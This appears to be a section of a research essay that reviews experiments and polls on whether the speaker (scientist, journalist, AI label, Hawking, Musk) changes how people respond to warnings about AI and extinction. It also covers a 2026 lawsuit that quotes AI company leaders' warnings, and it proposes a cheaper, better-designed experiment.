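### Scientists and news reports

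In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, published by the IZA institute in Bonn, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups, which removes doubt about who received which message. Four groups each read a short text about AI and the environment, and the fifth read nothing. The favourable text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The unfavourable text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text had two versions, one that named a scientist or a scientific study as its source and one that named a news article.

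Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each group's average rating differed from that of the people who read nothing, after adjusting for age, trust in scientists and other characteristics.

| Text | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from bad news to good moved opinion by about 50 points, while switching the source moved it by two at most. Participants trusted scientists more than news media, so equal trust in the two sources does not explain the small effect. Before the experiment, the group that read nothing had rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47, and the other participants gave similar ratings.

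Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes, including support for regulation and interest in buying AI products. The source of the news made a significant difference to only one of them. Good news from a scientist made people somewhat keener on AI-enabled fridges than the same news from a journalist. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. One sentence in the paper's discussion says that the messenger did matter, but this contradicts the results and the abstract, and the word "not" was probably left out by mistake.

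They also cite an experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues (2019). Varying how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was made no difference there either, but changing how the message was framed had a substantial effect.

These results apply only partly to warnings about extinction. The texts were about electricity use, which people can measure, and they gave figures and linked to their sources. Readers of a warning that AI will escape human control have no comparable figures, so they have more reason to consider who is speaking. The two sources were also fairly similar, because the scientist had no name or field and readers could assume that the news article was reporting scientists' work. Hovland and Weiss's students, by contrast, saw either Oppenheimer's name or *Pravda*'s. The experiment is good evidence that the word "scientist" adds little to a text with figures, but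 it did not test what Hawking's name added to a warning.

### An expert, an AI or no label

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. Unlike Hovland and Weiss, they also included a group that was told nothing about the source.

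The messages changed people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on that change, on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they intended to share it. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the lack of effect. The researchers therefore detected no added effect from attributing a text to an expert rather than presenting it without an author.

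Boissin, Costello and Alonso found much the same in conversations. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held, and an AI system then argued against it with facts. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI tool and others to a human expert. Both groups lost confidence in their beliefs, and the size of the loss did not differ significantly between them.

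People in both experiments could read the reasons for themselves, so if screening off holds, the speaker should have mattered less. In the July focus groups, the three company heads' warnings were themselves the reason for concern, so listeners who distrusted the men had little other reason to worry. This may explain why names seemed to matter in the focus groups but not in the experiments. But most readers could not have checked every fact in the experiments' messages, so some may have responded more to fluent writing than to good evidence. Student athletes' pay is also a far more familiar subject than human extinction.

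### Hawking and Musk on screen

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of threats to human survival, studied material about much more famous speakers. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then answered again. The items included a video of Musk's warnings, a CNN clip about Hawking's, and articles from Salon and Vox, according to *Paper Summary*, a post about the study.

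The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events that might cause extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. With 50 people per survey, chance is unlikely to explain the whole range, so some items probably worked better than others.

The Hawking clip seemed to be among the most effective, and readers of the post disagreed about why. One thought it worked because Hawking was known as a genius and, unlike Musk, was not politically divisive. Another doubted that reputation could explain it and pointed to James Barrat, a writer who also speaks in the clip and presents his case smoothly. Georgiadis's data cannot settle this, because the items differed in wording, length and medium as well as speaker. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, so the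 clip may have done well partly because it was a video.

Without a control group, it is also unclear how much of the rise the items caused. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, a problem that Kestin and Soares also had with their Harvard audience. Another reader pointed out that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general. The political difference matters because liberals were also the ones who responded to the company heads in July 2026.

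### What Americans think of AI scientists

A scientist's name can help a warning only if the audience thinks well of that kind of scientist. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The ratings covered credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists had the lowest overall rating.

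The low rating came mainly from one part of the prudence score, the belief that AI science has unintended consequences. People who hold that belief already accept something close to the second step of the AI risk argument. They might find a warning from Hinton or Bengio especially believable because it sounds like an admission, or they might decide that careless people are poor judges of danger. The Annenberg study measured general opinions, not reactions to a warning, so its results don't show which is more likely.

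It also found that political ideology predicted people's opinions of climate scientists much better than their opinions of AI scientists. AI researchers may therefore be able to reach both liberals and conservatives, which the three company heads failed to do in the July focus groups. Nobody seems to have tried the focus-group script with university scientists' names instead.

### Headlines about catastrophe

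The largest experiments on the subject varied the danger, not the speaker. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present problems, as Gebru and other critics had argued in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be uniform.

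In the first and third experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than to cause catastrophe.

This counts against the critics' claim about the public. It has less bearing on editors and legislators, who have limited space and time and may neglect one subject when they take up another.

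Hoes and Gilardi sorted the headlines by the outcome they described, not by who gave the warning. Even if some headlines named a scientist or a company head, no group saw the same headline with a different name. The experiments therefore show that a few headlines can change opinions slightly, but they cannot show whether it matters who gives the warning.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people to see which messages about AI would move the public to demand regulation. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

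They also argue that warnings from authority figures, including the extinction statement of 2023, attracted wide coverage without mobilising the public. They point out that few people searched online for "AI extinction", and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI. They explain this partly by people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Parents can easily imagine losing a child, whereas no AI takeover has happened for anyone to remember.

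The August focus groups fit this explanation, because Engagious had given them an example. But searches are a poor measure of belief. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Many people may accept a warning without acting on it, in which case a more impressive speaker would not necessarily help.

Trippenbach and colleagues also mention election research since the 1940s, which found that opinion leaders in voters' own communities influence them most. If the same is true of AI, a friend or colleague may be more persuasive than any prizewinner. None of these experiments tested that comparison.

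### A statement without its signatories

The Center for AI Safety built its 2023 statement around its signatories, but pollsters could show the public the sentence without their names. The research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample for their reasons, and about 31% of them disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* quotes only the sentence, so respondents probably did not see who had signed, though some may have heard about Hinton or Altman in the news.

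The 59% is therefore best read as support for the idea, with little influence from the signatories' names. It does not show how much the names would have added, which Rethink Priorities could have tested by showing them to half the respondents.

Those who disagreed mostly gave reasons that had nothing to do with the speakers:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
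| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of these objections are the same as the experts'. Andrew Ng made the "not yet" argument in 2015. A few respondents thought AI harmless because it has no consciousness or emotions, as John Searle had argued against Bostrom. One person, who admitted not fully understanding AI, did not see why people could not just shut down a dangerous computer. The third step is meant to answer that objection.

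The remark closest to an attack on the messengers was "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies". Respondents had not seen the signatories, so the lack of objections to them does not show that the public ignores the speaker. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but some of them still wanted controls on AI. The 26% who disagreed in the first poll therefore probably include people who take the danger fairly seriously.

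### Company leaders' words in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used company leaders' warnings in a lawsuit. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX (through its AI division) from developing more advanced models.

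Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the July incident and several later ones before quoting the companies' leaders. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", and Musk's phrase "civilization destruction". The lawyers comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

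The leaders' names serve a different purpose here than in the focus groups. The plaintiffs are suing the leaders' companies, and a company will find it awkward to call a danger absurd after its own chief executive has described it. This would be true even if the public thought the executives knew nothing about AI.

On Goldman's account, a warning deserves more weight if it harms the speaker's own interests, as being quoted in a lawsuit does. But the leaders may not have expected that harm. LeCun and Ng had accused large companies of using such fears to obtain favourable regulation, so the warnings could have looked profitable at the time. Altman made his remark about the end of the world before OpenAI existed, so he was not yet speaking against a company of his own. The complaint also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm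 from an AI catastrophe. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk, so that statement is less revealing than it sounds.

ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) adds that some company heads have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reported that Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, objected when AI companies warned in an open letter that society had a "limited window" to protect itself. The group accused them of crying for help while paying lobbyists to weaken regulation. Calling the companies hypocrites is consistent with citing their warnings as evidence, because the warnings can be true even if the companies act against them.

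A resident of Hawaii had already used this tactic in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, relying on the same remark by Altman to explain a federal lawsuit that sought to keep OpenAI's products out of the state. Florida and a group of eight other states have also sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, including teenagers.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave people the same text about extinction and varied only the speaker's field, and no such experiment appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest is part of Field's survey of 111 AI experts, which randomly gave each participant one of four passages. One was by Stuart Russell, one by Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose *Situational Awareness* describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a *Wired* news story about AI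 that did not mention existential risk.

Participants rated nine statements, including one about whether people overstate catastrophic risks, before and after reading a passage. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant differences between the passages. Participants rated Russell's passage the most convincing. This could reflect his standing as a leading AI researcher, but it could equally reflect a better argument, because he, Joy and Aschenbrenner had written different things. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect.

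A better experiment would give readers a single page that sets out the five steps, credited at random to a physicist, a philosopher, a machine learning researcher or nobody. Readers would rate each step separately, because a machine learning researcher's name might reasonably add weight to the second step but not to the third. A few questions about the text would show whether names matter less to people who have understood the argument. Half of each group could also read about the July incident, to check what Engagious found.

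This would cost little. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation. Four groups of that size would total 1,576 people. Testing whether the incident changes the effect of a name by that much would take eight groups, each twice as large, or 6,304 people. That is still far fewer than took part in the Zurich experiments. At the 75 cents that Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant, the larger experiment would cost about $4,700 before the recruitment website's fees.

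Choosing the names is harder. An experiment that used Hawking's name would test the effect of fame as well as physics, so the researchers would need little-known scholars with similar posts to isolate the effect of discipline, and famous ones to measure what fame adds. They should also avoid crediting people with words they did not write. One solution is to have a scholar from each field sign the same page and show each reader only one of the names. They could already do this for physics and AI with the article that Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote together in 2014.
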